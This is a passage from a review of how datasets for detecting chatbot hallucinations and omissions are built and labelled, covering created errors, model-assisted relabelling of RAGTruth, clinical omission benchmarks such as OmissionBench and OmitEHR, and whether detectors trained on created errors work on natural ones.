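HaluCheck, a dataset by Qiu and colleagues, is a more careful version of the same idea. It has over 42,000 pairs of sound and altered texts in English and Chinese. The texts are either factual passages or records of AI agents using tools. For the passages, the researchers first studied which facts models get wrong, and found that numbers and dates were especially prone to error. They then chose three kinds of alteration: attaching a fact to the wrong person or place, changing a number, and inventing a detail. They used three models from different developers to make the alterations,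 so that one model's patterns would not dominate, and kept a text only if all three models rated it highly.

They also controlled how hard the errors are to spot. In an obvious example, an Israeli music duo formed in 2010 and based in Tel Aviv becomes a Norwegian duo formed in 1985 and based in Reykjavik. In a subtle one, a record's catalogue number changes from 20-1637 to 20-1638 and its run of 29 weeks becomes 28. A team relying on natural errors would need a very large collection to cover each level of difficulty evenly.

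Basing the alterations on mistakes that models really make partly answers the objection that invented errors are unrealistic, but a detector may still score differently on natural errors.

### Removing a fact from a clinical note

Removing information to create an omission is harder than it sounds. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in detail. Its benchmark, OmissionBench, covers clinical notes rather than chatbot answers. Hospitals and surgeries increasingly use AI "scribes" to listen to consultations and draft the notes, and the researchers wanted to know whether software can detect when a fact from the consultation is missing.

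Notes written by clinicians, the obvious starting point for creating errors, may already contain many of their own. Fox and colleagues had a model compare 98 such notes, from two public collections, with transcripts of the simulated consultations they record. Every note had at least one discrepancy serious enough to affect the patient's understanding or care. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. These figures may overstate the problem, because a single model applied a strict standard and the notes in the first collection are brief by design. Even so, deleting a fact from such a note could leave one recorded gap among several unrecorded ones.

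The researchers therefore built their own answer key for every consultation. A model read only the transcript and extracted a fact sheet listing the facts a complete note must contain, each with a short supporting quotation, and the mistakes a scribe might plausibly make. Three more model calls audited the sheet. One checked that the transcript supports every item, another looked for trivia and important gaps, and a third looked for anything that could not have come from the transcript. The researchers allowed one revision and dropped sheets that still had serious problems.

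Getting the sheets right took several attempts. On the collection with recorded speech, 19 of the first 57 sheets failed, partly because the model had presented guesses about garbled words as facts. The researchers rewrote the instructions, removed a heading that described the actor's brief instead of the consultation, and allowed themselves to delete disputed items from the list of mistakes. After that, 4 of 57 failed. To test whether the sheets were complete, they used 27 consultations whose authors had already listed the facts. The model's sheets included 646 of the 650 facts listed.

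Next, a model repaired each clinician's note using the transcript and the fact sheet, changing as little as possible. It still made an average of 19 edits per note in one collection and 16 in the other. After a second round of repair, 17 of the 98 notes still failed the strictest check, and the researchers kept and logged them.

The researchers removed facts only after the note was repaired. One model located every statement of a candidate fact in the repaired note, and a second model checked the list. The researchers deleted all the statements for a complete removal, or only the main one for a partial removal. Where a deletion left broken grammar or a stranded clause, they tried to fix it.

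Models from two developers then examined the result. For a complete removal, they checked that the fact was gone, every deleted passage had stated it, and the note had lost nothing else and still read naturally. They did not see the transcript, because a model that could see it tended to flag that the fact still appeared there.

### Why many removals failed

Of the 126 complete removals, 71 (56%) passed, as did 114 of the 151 partial removals (75%). The researchers discarded the rest without trying to fix them.

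Repetition in clinical notes makes it very difficult to remove a fact cleanly. Of the 1,791 candidate facts in the repaired notes, 574 (32%) appeared in more than one place. Suppose a doctor records a penicillin allergy in the history section of a note, then writes in the plan that they chose another antibiotic because of it. Deleting only the first mention leaves the allergy in the plan, while deleting both leaves the choice of antibiotic unexplained.

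Of the 55 failed attempts to remove a fact completely, 29 left the fact somewhere in the note, 28 left a note that no longer read naturally, and 18 removed other facts (some failed in more than one way). The choice of target partly explains some of the failures, because an item such as "past surgical and medical history" contains several facts.

Finding every statement of a fact was hard even for models given only that task, and the second model corrected the first one's list for 23% of the facts. This step also cost the most, at $155.63 in model use, compared with $33.92 for verifying the results and $7.29 for the deletions.

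The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, each consisting of a repaired note and a version with one error. In 202 pairs the error is an added or altered statement, for comparison. The other 298 are omissions, of which 185 come from the procedure above and 113 from an earlier, less uniform one. The researchers graded the removed facts by clinical importance and sorted the pairs by how much of the fact survives. Five omission pairs are not part of the set used for evaluation, which leaves 293:

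| Surviving trace | What is left in the note | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None (complete removal) | Nothing that states the fact | 150 |
| Fragment | Part of the fact, often close to the deleted statement | 86 |
| Restatement | A second full or closely paraphrased statement of the fact | 57 |

Fox and colleagues argue that a benchmark with only complete removals would be unrepresentative, because removing a fact completely is the easier case to construct only when the note states it once. It is debatable whether a fact is missing if the note still states it elsewhere, but they point out that the remaining statement is nearly always under a different heading, so a reader has to search the whole note to find it. This concern is reasonable for a long clinical note, but a chatbot's answer may be only a few sentences long, and a fact that appears anywhere in it is hard to call missing.

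Chatbot answers are also not based on transcripts, so a team applying this procedure to them would first need experts to list what each answer should contain.

Fox and colleagues work for Composo, and Sebastian Fox, the lead author, is its chief executive. The company sells software for evaluating AI applications, and healthcare is one of its target industries, according to Maginative's *Composo Secures $2M to Help Enterprises Evaluate AI Applications*. Composo stands to gain from the study's main findings, that common LLM judges miss most omissions and that a method the researchers designed catches more of them. The researchers disclose this commercial interest and have released the pairs, the prompts and the judgements on them, so others can check the work. The figures on failed removals give less cause for suspicion, since they mostly show how much trouble the researchers had.

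### Two ways for a created label to be wrong

The label on a created error records what the builder meant to do, which may not match the text.

A model told to make an error may fail to make one. For example, one of the four methods in the HaluEval prompt was to give an answer that is too general or too specific. If the question is where the Eiffel Tower stands and the right answer is Paris, "in France" is too general but still true. A detector that accepts it is right, but is scored as missing a hallucination because the answer is labeled as one.

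Qiu and colleagues had people check 100 examples from each part of HaluCheck. About 98% of the alterations were valid in the factual passages, compared with 92% in the English agent records and 84% in the Chinese ones. The checkers could see the labels they were confirming, which may have made them more likely to agree. Invalid alterations also occurred in an omission dataset, in the 29 notes where a deleted fact survived. Without the verification step, these notes would have entered the benchmark as complete omissions.

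The supposedly clean text may also already contain errors. Qiu and colleagues treat their Wikipedia passages and reference answers as free of hallucinations. If one in ten of those texts contained an error, a perfect detector would flag them and be scored as having a 10% false-alarm rate, while a weaker detector that missed the errors would score better. Repairing the text first reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. In OmissionBench, a physician among the authors confirmed that one "clean" note omitted the patient's age, which the transcript gave.

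Comparing a detector's ratings of the two versions of a text gives some protection against errors that appear in both, because those errors cannot explain why the detector rates one version lower. Judging each text alone, as the detector would have to in use, removes this protection.

A person can quickly check whether an inserted error is really an error, because the record shows where it is. Confirming that a text is clean still requires someone to read all of it for unmarked errors, which is the work builders hoped to avoid by creating the errors themselves.

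## The case for taking labels from language models and existing records

Supporters of automatic labels argue that a language model can do most of the reading that labelling by hand and creating errors both require. They add that in some fields professionals did the hardest part years ago, when they decided what was worth recording.

Supporters first point to how long expert labelling takes. For *VeriFact* (2025), which checks statements in clinical summaries against patients' health records, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements, with three clinicians on each. This took them 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgement. A team might manage that once for a test set, but hardly for training data, or again for every new model.

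People also make more mistakes than you might expect from the phrase "human-verified." According to Chen and colleagues, individual annotators for TRIVIA+ were right only about 77% of the time after two rounds of training. A model that did as well as one annotator would save money, and some evidence from medicine suggests that models can. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that deal with patients, a panel of LLM judges rated the agents on six qualities, such as clinical safety. Depending on the quality, the panel's ratings were within one point of the clinicians' 79% to 93% of the time, while clinicians were within one point of each other 63% to 93% of the time.

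It is easier for a language model judge to come within a point of an expert's rating than to agree with the expert that an answer contains an error. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median agreement with experts of 83% across 13 studies. Agreement also depends on which experts the judge is compared with. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

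### Errors that the RAGTruth annotators missed

The best evidence for using models as annotators comes from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), because people had already labelled it with some care. It contains nearly 18,000 texts that six models wrote from supplied material: answers to everyday questions, news summaries and descriptions of businesses. Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field independently marked the hallucinations in each text. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a text contained any, and a third review followed where their markings differed considerably.

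Yu and colleagues relabelled 2,675 texts from the test portion in two stages. First, a language model audited every text, and the researchers kept the original labels wherever the model agreed with them. It disagreed on 1,546 texts, or 58%. Two of the researchers then independently reviewed each of these and settled their differences by discussion. In 676 of the 1,546, the original annotators had marked no error at all. The relabelling added 3,540 marked passages, which the researchers sorted by pattern:

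| Pattern | Example | Added passages |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | The source describes Turkey as the easiest place from which to enter Syria, and the text calls it a "common route" | 1,367 (38.6%) |
| Numeric or logical inconsistency | The source counts 95 sick passengers and 5 sick crew, and the text has "100 passengers and 5 crew" | 900 (25.4%) |
| Inference stated as fact | The source discusses whether a fraternity could sue a magazine and would have to establish damages, and the text states that it cannot show financial harm | 621 (17.5%) |
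| Interference from prior knowledge | The source names a plaintiff "Joe Doe", and the text calls him "John Doe" | 286 (8.1%) |
| Other | | 366 (10.3%) |

Tired annotators could easily miss most of these errors. "John Doe" looks right because it is the usual placeholder name, and the figures for the illness look right because 100 and 5 both appear in the source.

Yu and colleagues seem to have applied much the same written definition as Niu and colleagues, but more strictly, which could also explain some of the added errors. Niu and colleagues had already told annotators to mark information that was missing from the source even if it might be true, and their categories included inferred details and subjective assumptions. The stricter reading matters more for generalisations and for inferences stated as fact, which make up 56% of the added passages, than for numeric errors, which are wrong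 under any definition. Some readers would accept "common route", for example, as a fair paraphrase.

### How far to trust the new labels

Yu and colleagues checked 70 of the 1,129 texts on which the model had agreed with the original labels, and found the labels more than 98% accurate. That means at most one mistake in 70, so the true error rate could still be 7% or 8%, or around 80 wrong labels among the 1,129 texts.

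The texts that the two researchers reviewed are harder to judge. The paper does not report how often they disagreed at first, or whether they could see the model's verdict while reviewing. It also gives 1,546 both as the number of texts the model flagged and as the number whose labels differ from the originals. If both figures are correct, the researchers never restored an original label, which would be surprising. If either is imprecise, readers cannot tell how often the researchers overruled the model.

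The researchers also used the new labels to test a detector they had built from language models. It found 89% of the answers with hallucinations and 83% of the summaries with them. It found only 72% on RAGTruth++, a separate relabelling of 408 answers and summaries that two annotators reviewed independently. Those texts may be harder, but the way the new labels were made may also have raised the detector's scores. If a model chooses which texts people review, errors that models tend to overlook will stay unlabelled, and missing them won't lower the score of a detector built from models.

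The central finding is still credible because RAGTruth++ also supports it. Its annotators increased the number of marked passages in those 408 texts from 86 to 865.

Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, found the same problem in news summaries. They prompted a model to suggest as many errors as it could, then judged each suggestion themselves. Recorded errors rose 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had passed as consistent with the source, 128 contained errors. The researchers could not decide whether some suggestions were errors, so they dropped 181 summaries, which probably made the dataset easier than real use.

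### Why people need to review the model's flags

A model's labels are hard to interpret without that human decision. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) gave three LLM judges 176 RAGTruth texts that the original annotators had marked clean but a trained detector had flagged. The judges reported hallucinations in 74%, 78% and 98% of them. Some of these texts probably contain errors that the annotators missed. But the judge with the highest figure, Google's Gemma 2, also flagged more than 94% of texts from which software had deleted the claims it considered unsupported. Mulakkayala and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate missed errors from false alarms.

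*LEMON* (2026) used Qwen2.5-32B, another of those three judges, to label new answers to the RAGTruth tasks, and then examined a sample. Most of the passages the model flagged were real errors. Most of its mistakes were false alarms, and it rarely missed a clear hallucination. If this pattern is typical, it makes sense to have a model flag passages and people review them, because reviewers can reject a false alarm but never see an error that the model missed.

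It may not be typical of medicine. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four LLM judges with clinicians on whether 50 medical answers expressed appropriate uncertainty. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians. A team that reviewed only the answers such judges flagged would leave many of that clinician's objections out of the dataset. Comparing the judges with one another would not reveal the problem, since all four erred in the same direction.

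The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of annotator. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) had several models label answers to simulated mental health questions, and the models found different numbers of hallucinations and omissions. Agreement between three of the models was close to chance, with an average kappa of 0.118, on the simpler task of labelling whether an answer advised the user to manage symptoms at home, see a doctor, or seek tests or a specialist. These were small models, much weaker than the best ones now, but teams often choose small models when they have a lot to label.

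### Testing a detector against a model's labels

Valjakka and colleagues point out that researchers often use automatic labels without checking whether they measure the intended kind of error. Chen and colleagues measured what this can do to a test. They had a commercial language model label the TRIVIA+ answers for faithfulness, and 74.9% of its labels were correct by the standard of the human ones. They then scored the same detectors against both sets of labels, and against human labels of which they had flipped 15% at random. The F1 scores were:

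| Detector | Human labels | LLM's labels | Human labels, 15% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with three examples in its prompt | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.613 |
| LLM judge with an automatically improved prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 0.607 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several answers to one question | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.611 |
| Small model trained on human labels | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.620 |

Chen and colleagues do not name the model that produced the labels, but it was almost certainly their plain LLM judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The labeling model and the judge used the same prompt and have the same accuracy. The judge is also the only detector without a score against the LLM's labels, which makes sense if those labels were its own.

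The first two detectors in the table are variants of that judge, so the test is circular, and they score higher when they repeat the labeller's mistakes. In the published accuracy figures, the judge with three examples agrees with the LLM's labels on 93.0% of answers and with the human labels on 73.8%. With yes or no labels, these figures imply that the labeller and the detector are both wrong on about 22% of answers. The labeller is wrong on 25%, so the detector repeats nearly nine in ten of its mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on only about 62% of answers.

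Shared mistakes do not explain all of the inflation. Judging by its precision and recall, the labeller flagged about 47% of the answers, whereas people found hallucinations in about 35%. F1 tends to rise with the share of positives, which probably explains why SelfCheckGPT's F1 was higher even though its accuracy fell slightly, from 75.7% to 74.7%.

The LLM's labels also distort the ranking of the detectors. All four score within 0.03 of each other against human labels, but the best scores 0.22 higher than the worst against the LLM's labels. A team relying on the LLM's labels would see a clear winner where there is hardly any difference.

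Random flips have the opposite effect, because most of them fall on answers that the detector had classified correctly, which are then counted as errors. If a detector is right on 73.8% of answers and 15% of the labels flip, its expected accuracy is 0.85 × 73.8% + 0.15 × 26.2%, or 66.7%. Chen and colleagues measured 65.6%. Random mistakes lower every detector's score and bring the scores closer together, but they do not favour detectors that resemble the labeller.

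Human mistakes are not random either, so the researchers also imitated them by replacing some final labels with the votes of annotators who had disagreed. The scores stayed about the same or fell. For testing, then, the kind of labeling mistake matters more than the number of mistakes, and a model's mistakes inflate other models' scores.

Mistakes in training labels did much less damage. When Chen and colleagues trained the small model on the LLM's labels and tested it on human ones, its F1 was 0.643, compared with 0.663 after training on human labels. Random flips in the training labels lowered F1 slightly more, to 0.631, but the researchers report no significant difference between random mistakes and those that depend on the answer's content, which their introduction singles out as the harmful kind. These results support their advice to accept imperfect labels for training but not for testing.

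Models have improved greatly since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and more accurate labellers make fewer mistakes that they could share. But even a very accurate labeller may not be good enough when errors are rare. If 2% of the items contain errors, a labeller that is right 95% of the time makes more than twice as many mistakes as there are real errors.

### Learning what matters from clinicians' summaries

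Omissions are harder for a model to label, because it has to determine what matters before it can look for what is missing. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) takes that decision from existing records. It covers one kind of clinical summary, the "brief hospital course", which is the part of a discharge summary that recounts a patient's stay. Clinicians have written these for decades, and each one shows which facts from the notes its writer thought worth including.

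The Stanford team collected 5,000 hospital admissions, with all the notes from each stay and the summary a clinician wrote at the end. Software split the notes into 2.9 million sentences. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then compared every sentence with the clinician's summary and gave it one of three labels.

In one example, the summary attributes a patient's symptoms to a flare of bronchiectasis (a lung disease), pneumonia or a virus. A sentence in the notes listing the same causes is labeled "directly included". A sentence saying the patient has chronic bronchiectasis and three days of worsening breathlessness is "indirectly related", because it supports the summary but adds details. The routine remark that "all other systems" were negative is "not related".

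The model labelled 5.9% of sentences as directly included and 30.5% as indirectly related. The job cost $678. Reading each sentence once at the pace of VeriFact's clinicians would have taken nearly 118,000 hours.

The researchers then trained a much smaller model on 3,500 of the admissions to predict these labels without seeing the summary. They counted sentences as important whether they were directly included in the summary or only indirectly related to it. The model uses a sentence's wording, its position in the record and the surrounding sentences to estimate the probability that a clinician's summary would reflect it.

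To check a new AI-written summary, the trained model scores every sentence in that patient's notes and keeps the 100 highest. An LLM judge then compares each of these with the new summary, using the same three labels. In symbols, the candidate omissions are

{ *s* in the top 100 by *f*(*s*) : *c*(*s*) = 0 }

where *f*(*s*) is the estimated probability that a clinician would include sentence *s*, and *c*(*s*) is 0 if the new summary does not cover it. Each check costs between 3 and 13 cents.

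### How the labels and the omissions held up

To test the labels, two internal medicine clinicians independently labelled 300 sentences. They agreed with each other on 81.0% of the sentences (kappa 0.647). GPT-5-mini agreed less often with either clinician, on 70.7% of sentences with one (kappa 0.454) and 68.7% with the other (kappa 0.414).

Some of that gap may come from sentences that have no clear label. The clinicians disagreed most often about whether a sentence was indirectly related or not related at all, the same line the researchers used to separate important sentences from unimportant ones. In 58 cases, the two clinicians agreed on a label and GPT-5-mini gave a different one. A third annotator, who did not know who had given which label, sided with the model in 26 of them.

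A milder form of the circularity in TRIVIA+ may appear here. On the 300 sentences, the trained model ranked importance slightly better than GPT-5-mini when judged against GPT-5-mini's own labels and slightly worse when judged against the clinicians' labels, though neither difference was statistically significant. When the researchers counted only directly included sentences as important, the trained model did better against the clinicians' labels too, significantly so on one of two measures. This narrower definition may be better for training.

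The more important test is whether the system finds real omissions. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write summaries for 25 admissions and ran two methods on them: OmitEHR, and an alternative in which GPT-5-mini judged the importance of every sentence. In a blinded review, two board-certified clinicians examined the ten highest-ranked candidates from each method. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary from OmitEHR and 3.3 from the alternative. Both clinicians confirmed an average of 2.8 from OmitEHR and 0.7 from the alternative.

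So learning from past summaries worked better here than asking a model what matters, and the advantage was larger by the stricter count. The size of the benefit is less certain. Every candidate came with a short explanation from a language model, which may have swayed the clinicians. The researchers included no candidates they knew to be wrong, so they could not measure how often the clinicians would accept a wrong one. Each candidate was a sentence, so a missing fact may have been counted twice if two sentences worded it differently.

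The figure of 5.6 is also not the total number of omissions in a summary. To count them all, clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences of notes per admission, which the researchers lacked the resources to do. The review therefore shows that many of the flagged omissions were real, but not how many others the system missed. A dataset that treated everything unflagged as complete would contain an unknown number of false negatives.

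### Records a chatbot could use

For chatbot answers, the nearest equivalent to these summaries is a collection of professionals' replies to similar questions, such as doctors' answers to patients' messages or counsellors' answers on a public forum. A model could list the points in each reply and count how often each point appears for a given kind of question. If most counsellors who answered a message about self-harm asked whether the person was safe, a chatbot's failure to ask would be a possible omission.

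This would be less precise than OmitEHR, which starts from facts about one patient. Two people who ask about the same drug may need different warnings, and a point common in past replies may not apply to either of them. Experts would still have to confirm the candidates, but they would have a list to work from.

Past practice also limits what the method can find. If clinicians at a hospital habitually leave something out of their summaries, OmitEHR learns to treat it as unimportant and ranks it too low to be checked. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries may not contain everything of clinical importance, and the discrepancies that Fox and colleagues found in clinicians' notes suggest that such gaps could be common. A detector trained on these records can therefore catch a chatbot's omissions only when clinicians usually include the missing information.

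Clinical guidelines, crisis-line protocols and legal checklists are a partial remedy because they set out what professionals ought to cover and can expose what is habitually left out. However, they are general and contain little that is specific to a particular user. They also need updating, but a team can replace an outdated guideline, whereas good records of past practice may become harder to find. Lin and colleagues used summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. As AI drafts more of these documents, newer records will increasingly reflect what models include, and a detector trained on them could learn to treat the models' usual omissions as normal.

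## Whether results on created errors hold for real ones

Created errors are cheap to produce, but they are useful only if detectors respond to them much as they do to the natural errors that chatbots make. Supporters of hand-labelling expect detectors to score higher on created errors than on natural ones. They also expect that training on created errors will teach a detector to recognise traces of how the errors were made. Chen and colleagues share this view and call such benchmarks "deceptive".

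Supporters of created errors expect a detector trained to notice changed dates or invented details to also notice those a model produces by accident. This should work best if builders copy the mistakes models actually make, as Qiu and colleagues tried to do. The question matters less to people who take labels from models or existing records, since they mostly label natural errors.

The predictions about scores and about training need separate evidence, because a set of created errors could be too easy as a test and still be useful for training a detector.

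### Scores on created and natural errors

Chen and colleagues ran the same kinds of detector on four sets of answers to questions with reference texts. In HaluEval, ChatGPT wrote the errors on instruction. The errors in the other three sets are natural. For the fine-tuned detector, the researchers trained a small model separately on each set, except for Dolly, which has only 100 answers. The F1 scores were:

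| Detector | HaluEval (created) | RAGTruth (natural) | Dolly (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 0.870 | 0.342 | 0.664 | 0.614 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| LLM judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.694 |
| LLM judge with three examples | 0.828 | 0.628 | 0.646 | 0.692 |
| LLM judge with an improved prompt | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.645 | 0.670 |
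| Fine-tuned small model | 0.996 | 0.671 | – | 0.663 |
| *Flagging every answer (calculated)* | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

Every detector did best on the created errors, but F1 rises with the share of answers that contain an error. That share is half in HaluEval and about 18% in the RAGTruth test set, judging by the published accuracy, precision and recall. The last row of the table shows how much this difference affects F1.

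The gap between the plain LLM judge's results on HaluEval and RAGTruth is explained entirely by how common errors are in each dataset. The published figures imply that the judge caught 87% of the errors in HaluEval, with a false-alarm rate of 24%, and 86% of those in RAGTruth, with a false-alarm rate of 21%. It did somewhat worse on TRIVIA+, where it caught 82% of the errors and had a false-alarm rate of 29%.

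The fine-tuned model did worse on natural errors than on created ones. Its recall was 99% on HaluEval and 70% on RAGTruth, and its false-alarm rates were 0.1% and about 9%. After training, this small model was right about 99.6% of HaluEval answers, while the judge, a far larger model, was wrong about nearly one in five. The small model had probably found some regularity in how ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers. When Chen and colleagues plotted the answers by text similarity, HaluEval's errors were separate from its sound answers, while the natural errors in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ were mixed in with the sound ones.

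This evidence is still weaker than it looks, because Chen and colleagues trained and tested each fine-tuned detector within one dataset. The comparison shows that a detector trained on HaluEval finds HaluEval's errors easy, but not that it would fail on RAGTruth. They leave training on one dataset and testing on another to future work.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) made the comparison in the opposite direction, training detectors on natural errors and testing them on created ones. The detectors are small classifiers that use a language model's internal signals as it processes a text. After training only on RAGTruth's natural errors, they reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's questions and answers. (AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random faulty text above a random sound one, so 0.5 is chance.) For three of the four language models used, this was higher than on RAGTruth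 itself. On HaluEval's summaries, however, the detectors reached only 0.64 to 0.70, well below their results on RAGTruth's summaries, so created errors are not always easier to detect than natural ones.

Two other comparisons do support the sceptics. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of software that checks citations, GPT-5.1 caught 85% of the false references made by altering real ones, but only 66% of those generated by a language model. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 147 mistakes that newspapers had later corrected, all of them fixable by replacing words. GPT-5.4's F1 for finding the faulty sentence was 10.6%, far below its results on created errors. However, journalists' mistakes may differ from a chatbot's.

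### A detector trained on inserted errors

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) directly tested the prediction about training. They used peer reviews of machine-learning papers and counted a claim about a paper as a hallucination if the paper did not support it. They had a language model rewrite individual sentences in human-written reviews to introduce a chosen type of error, then discarded rewrites that had not changed the meaning.

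The researchers trained detectors on altered reviews from one conference and tested them on 1,161 unaltered reviews from another. Two experts had already compared those reviews with the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found hallucinations in 20 reviews. In examples of the errors that the researchers found in real reviews, one reviewer asked why a threshold was 0.5 when the paper had set it at 0.2, and another wrote "phi-3" for a model called Phi-2.

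| Detector | Errors caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on inserted errors | 20 | 252 (22.1%) | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 (29.5%) | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on inserted errors | 16 | 264 (23.1%) | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14 | 388 (34.0%) | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 20 | 376 (33.0%) | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, untrained | 17 | 3 (0.3%) | 85% |

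Lin and colleagues emphasise that the trained Qwen3-32B caught every natural error. There were only 20, so the 95% confidence interval for its recall extends down to about 83%. The model also raised about 250 false alarms, so someone checking its flags would reject more than 12 for every one they kept.

Training on inserted errors evidently helped both models detect real ones. After training, the larger model raised 85 fewer false alarms and caught no fewer errors, while the smaller model caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms. The larger model's high recall alone is not evidence that the training transferred, because the model caught 19 errors without it. Neither trained model matched Claude Opus 4.7, which missed three errors and raised three false alarms with no special training.

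The results on inserted errors also understated the false-alarm rate. On altered and unaltered reviews from the second conference, the trained Qwen3-32B had a precision of 87% and a recall of 85%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 13%. On the ordinary reviews, the rate was 22%, possibly because the researchers had built the dataset from reviews that agreed with the final assessment of the paper, so its unaltered reviews were probably tidier than usual. The detector also flagged reviewers who were merely repeating a paper's exaggerated claims.

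Lin and colleagues tested whether the detector had learned patterns specific to the model that inserted the errors. F1 hardly changed when they used two other models to insert them, which rules out dependence on one model's patterns but not on patterns common to all three. The natural errors are more reassuring on this point because people wrote both the sound and the faulty reviews, so a detector that only recognised machine-written sentences would have had little basis for distinguishing them.

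For the same reason, the result does not show whether findings on created errors hold for real chatbot errors. The 20 errors were human mistakes in human writing, whereas a chatbot writes both its sound and its faulty answers.

### Learning the style instead of the error

For *Lost in Speech*, Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026) collected news articles in English, Russian and Kazakh and had language models write false versions of them. People wrote all the true texts in the dataset and models wrote all the false ones, so a detector could do well by recognising machine writing without checking the facts.

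To separate the two, the researchers tested detectors on all four combinations in Russian. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rewrite 290 truthful articles without changing any facts, and they took human-written falsehoods from a fact-checking organisation. The detectors, two language models called ReMBERT and mDeBERTa that the researchers had trained on the original dataset, flagged these shares of the texts:

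| Text | ReMBERT | mDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| True, written by a person | 0.352 | 0.221 |
| True, rewritten by a model | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| False, written by a person | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| False, written by a model | 0.986 | 0.893 |

Rewriting truthful articles in a language model's style raised ReMBERT's flag rate from 0.352 to 1.000. Such a detector would flag almost every chatbot answer. mDeBERTa also reacted to the style, but it still flagged false machine-written texts more often than true ones. Two detectors trained on the same data can therefore learn different things, and their ordinary test scores would not show the difference.

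Aristombayeva and colleagues also report that these detectors did at least as well on real misinformation as on created errors, with F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.88 (averaged over the true and false classes). These scores may not show that detection skill transfers, because the detectors had no source to check the texts against. The true texts were articles from established news outlets and the false ones were stories and claims in circulation, so they differed in more than truth, as the researchers acknowledge. ReMBERT could have produced much the same results by learning to recognise ordinary articles from those outlets and flagging everything else.

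Answer length can also reveal the label. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of sound and hallucinated answers to questions about financial filings. The hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the sound ones 35.0. No hallucinated answer had fewer than 28 words, while half the sound ones had 25 or fewer, so a detector could correctly identify half the sound answers just by counting words. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers in HaluEval also tend to be longer.

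Detectors that use a model's internal signals can also get inflated scores when the model processes a ready-made answer instead of writing its own. According to *PARALLAX* (2026), this raised AUROC by up to 0.43 in four of six widely used datasets, and most established detectors fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for it.

Training on natural errors doesn't guarantee that a detector learns to recognize hallucinations, however. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found hallucinations in 86% of Llama-2-7B's business descriptions in RAGTruth but only about half of its other texts. A rule that flagged every business description and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.73 to 0.75 for a leading detector. Detectors trained on RAGTruth did little better than chance on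 another dataset. If a detector trained on created errors fails on natural ones, the cause may therefore be the change of dataset rather than the use of created errors.

### A test that would settle the question

A decisive test would be to train a detector on created errors and evaluate it on natural errors from the same domain and chatbot. It would also include error-free answers rewritten by the same process as the faulty ones.

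Suppose a team wants to detect hallucinations in one chatbot's answers about medication. Clinicians first label a large sample of its ordinary answers, and the team sets aside some of the questions and their answers for testing. A model then inserts errors into some of the remaining accurate answers and rewrites others without changing any facts. The team trains the detector on both groups and tests it on the answers it set aside. These include answers with errors the chatbot made itself, unchanged accurate answers, and accurate answers rewritten by the same model.

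If the detector flags the rewritten error-free answers much more often than the untouched ones, it has learned the style of the rewriting. If it treats both alike but misses many natural errors, the created errors were too easy or of the wrong kind. The team also needs to compare the detector with an untrained version, since HalluPeer's untrained models already caught most errors, and with a version trained on an equal number of natural errors. Without the second comparison, nobody could tell whether a poor result came from using created errors or from the difficulty of the task.

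The created and real errors have to come from the same domain, because a change of domain alone can leave a detector barely better than chance. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), classifiers based on models' internal signals had an average AUROC of 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in others.

The results should also include the detector's verdicts on each sound answer and its altered copy as a pair, because a detector that flags both counts as catching the error without having distinguished the two. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) used pairs of clinical notes that differ by one sentence and found that models often gave both notes the same verdict, even when they had located the relevant text.

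The same design could work for omissions, which none of the studies above tested separately. The error-free comparison answers would then need deletions too, so a team could remove an important warning from some answers and an unimportant detail of similar length from others. A detector that flagged both equally often would be responding to gaps in the prose rather than to the loss of important information.

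### Near misses in medicine, law and finance

Few studies have tried anything like this. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey, calls training on synthetic data and testing on real data the most trustworthy check in its field, but says it is still uncommon.

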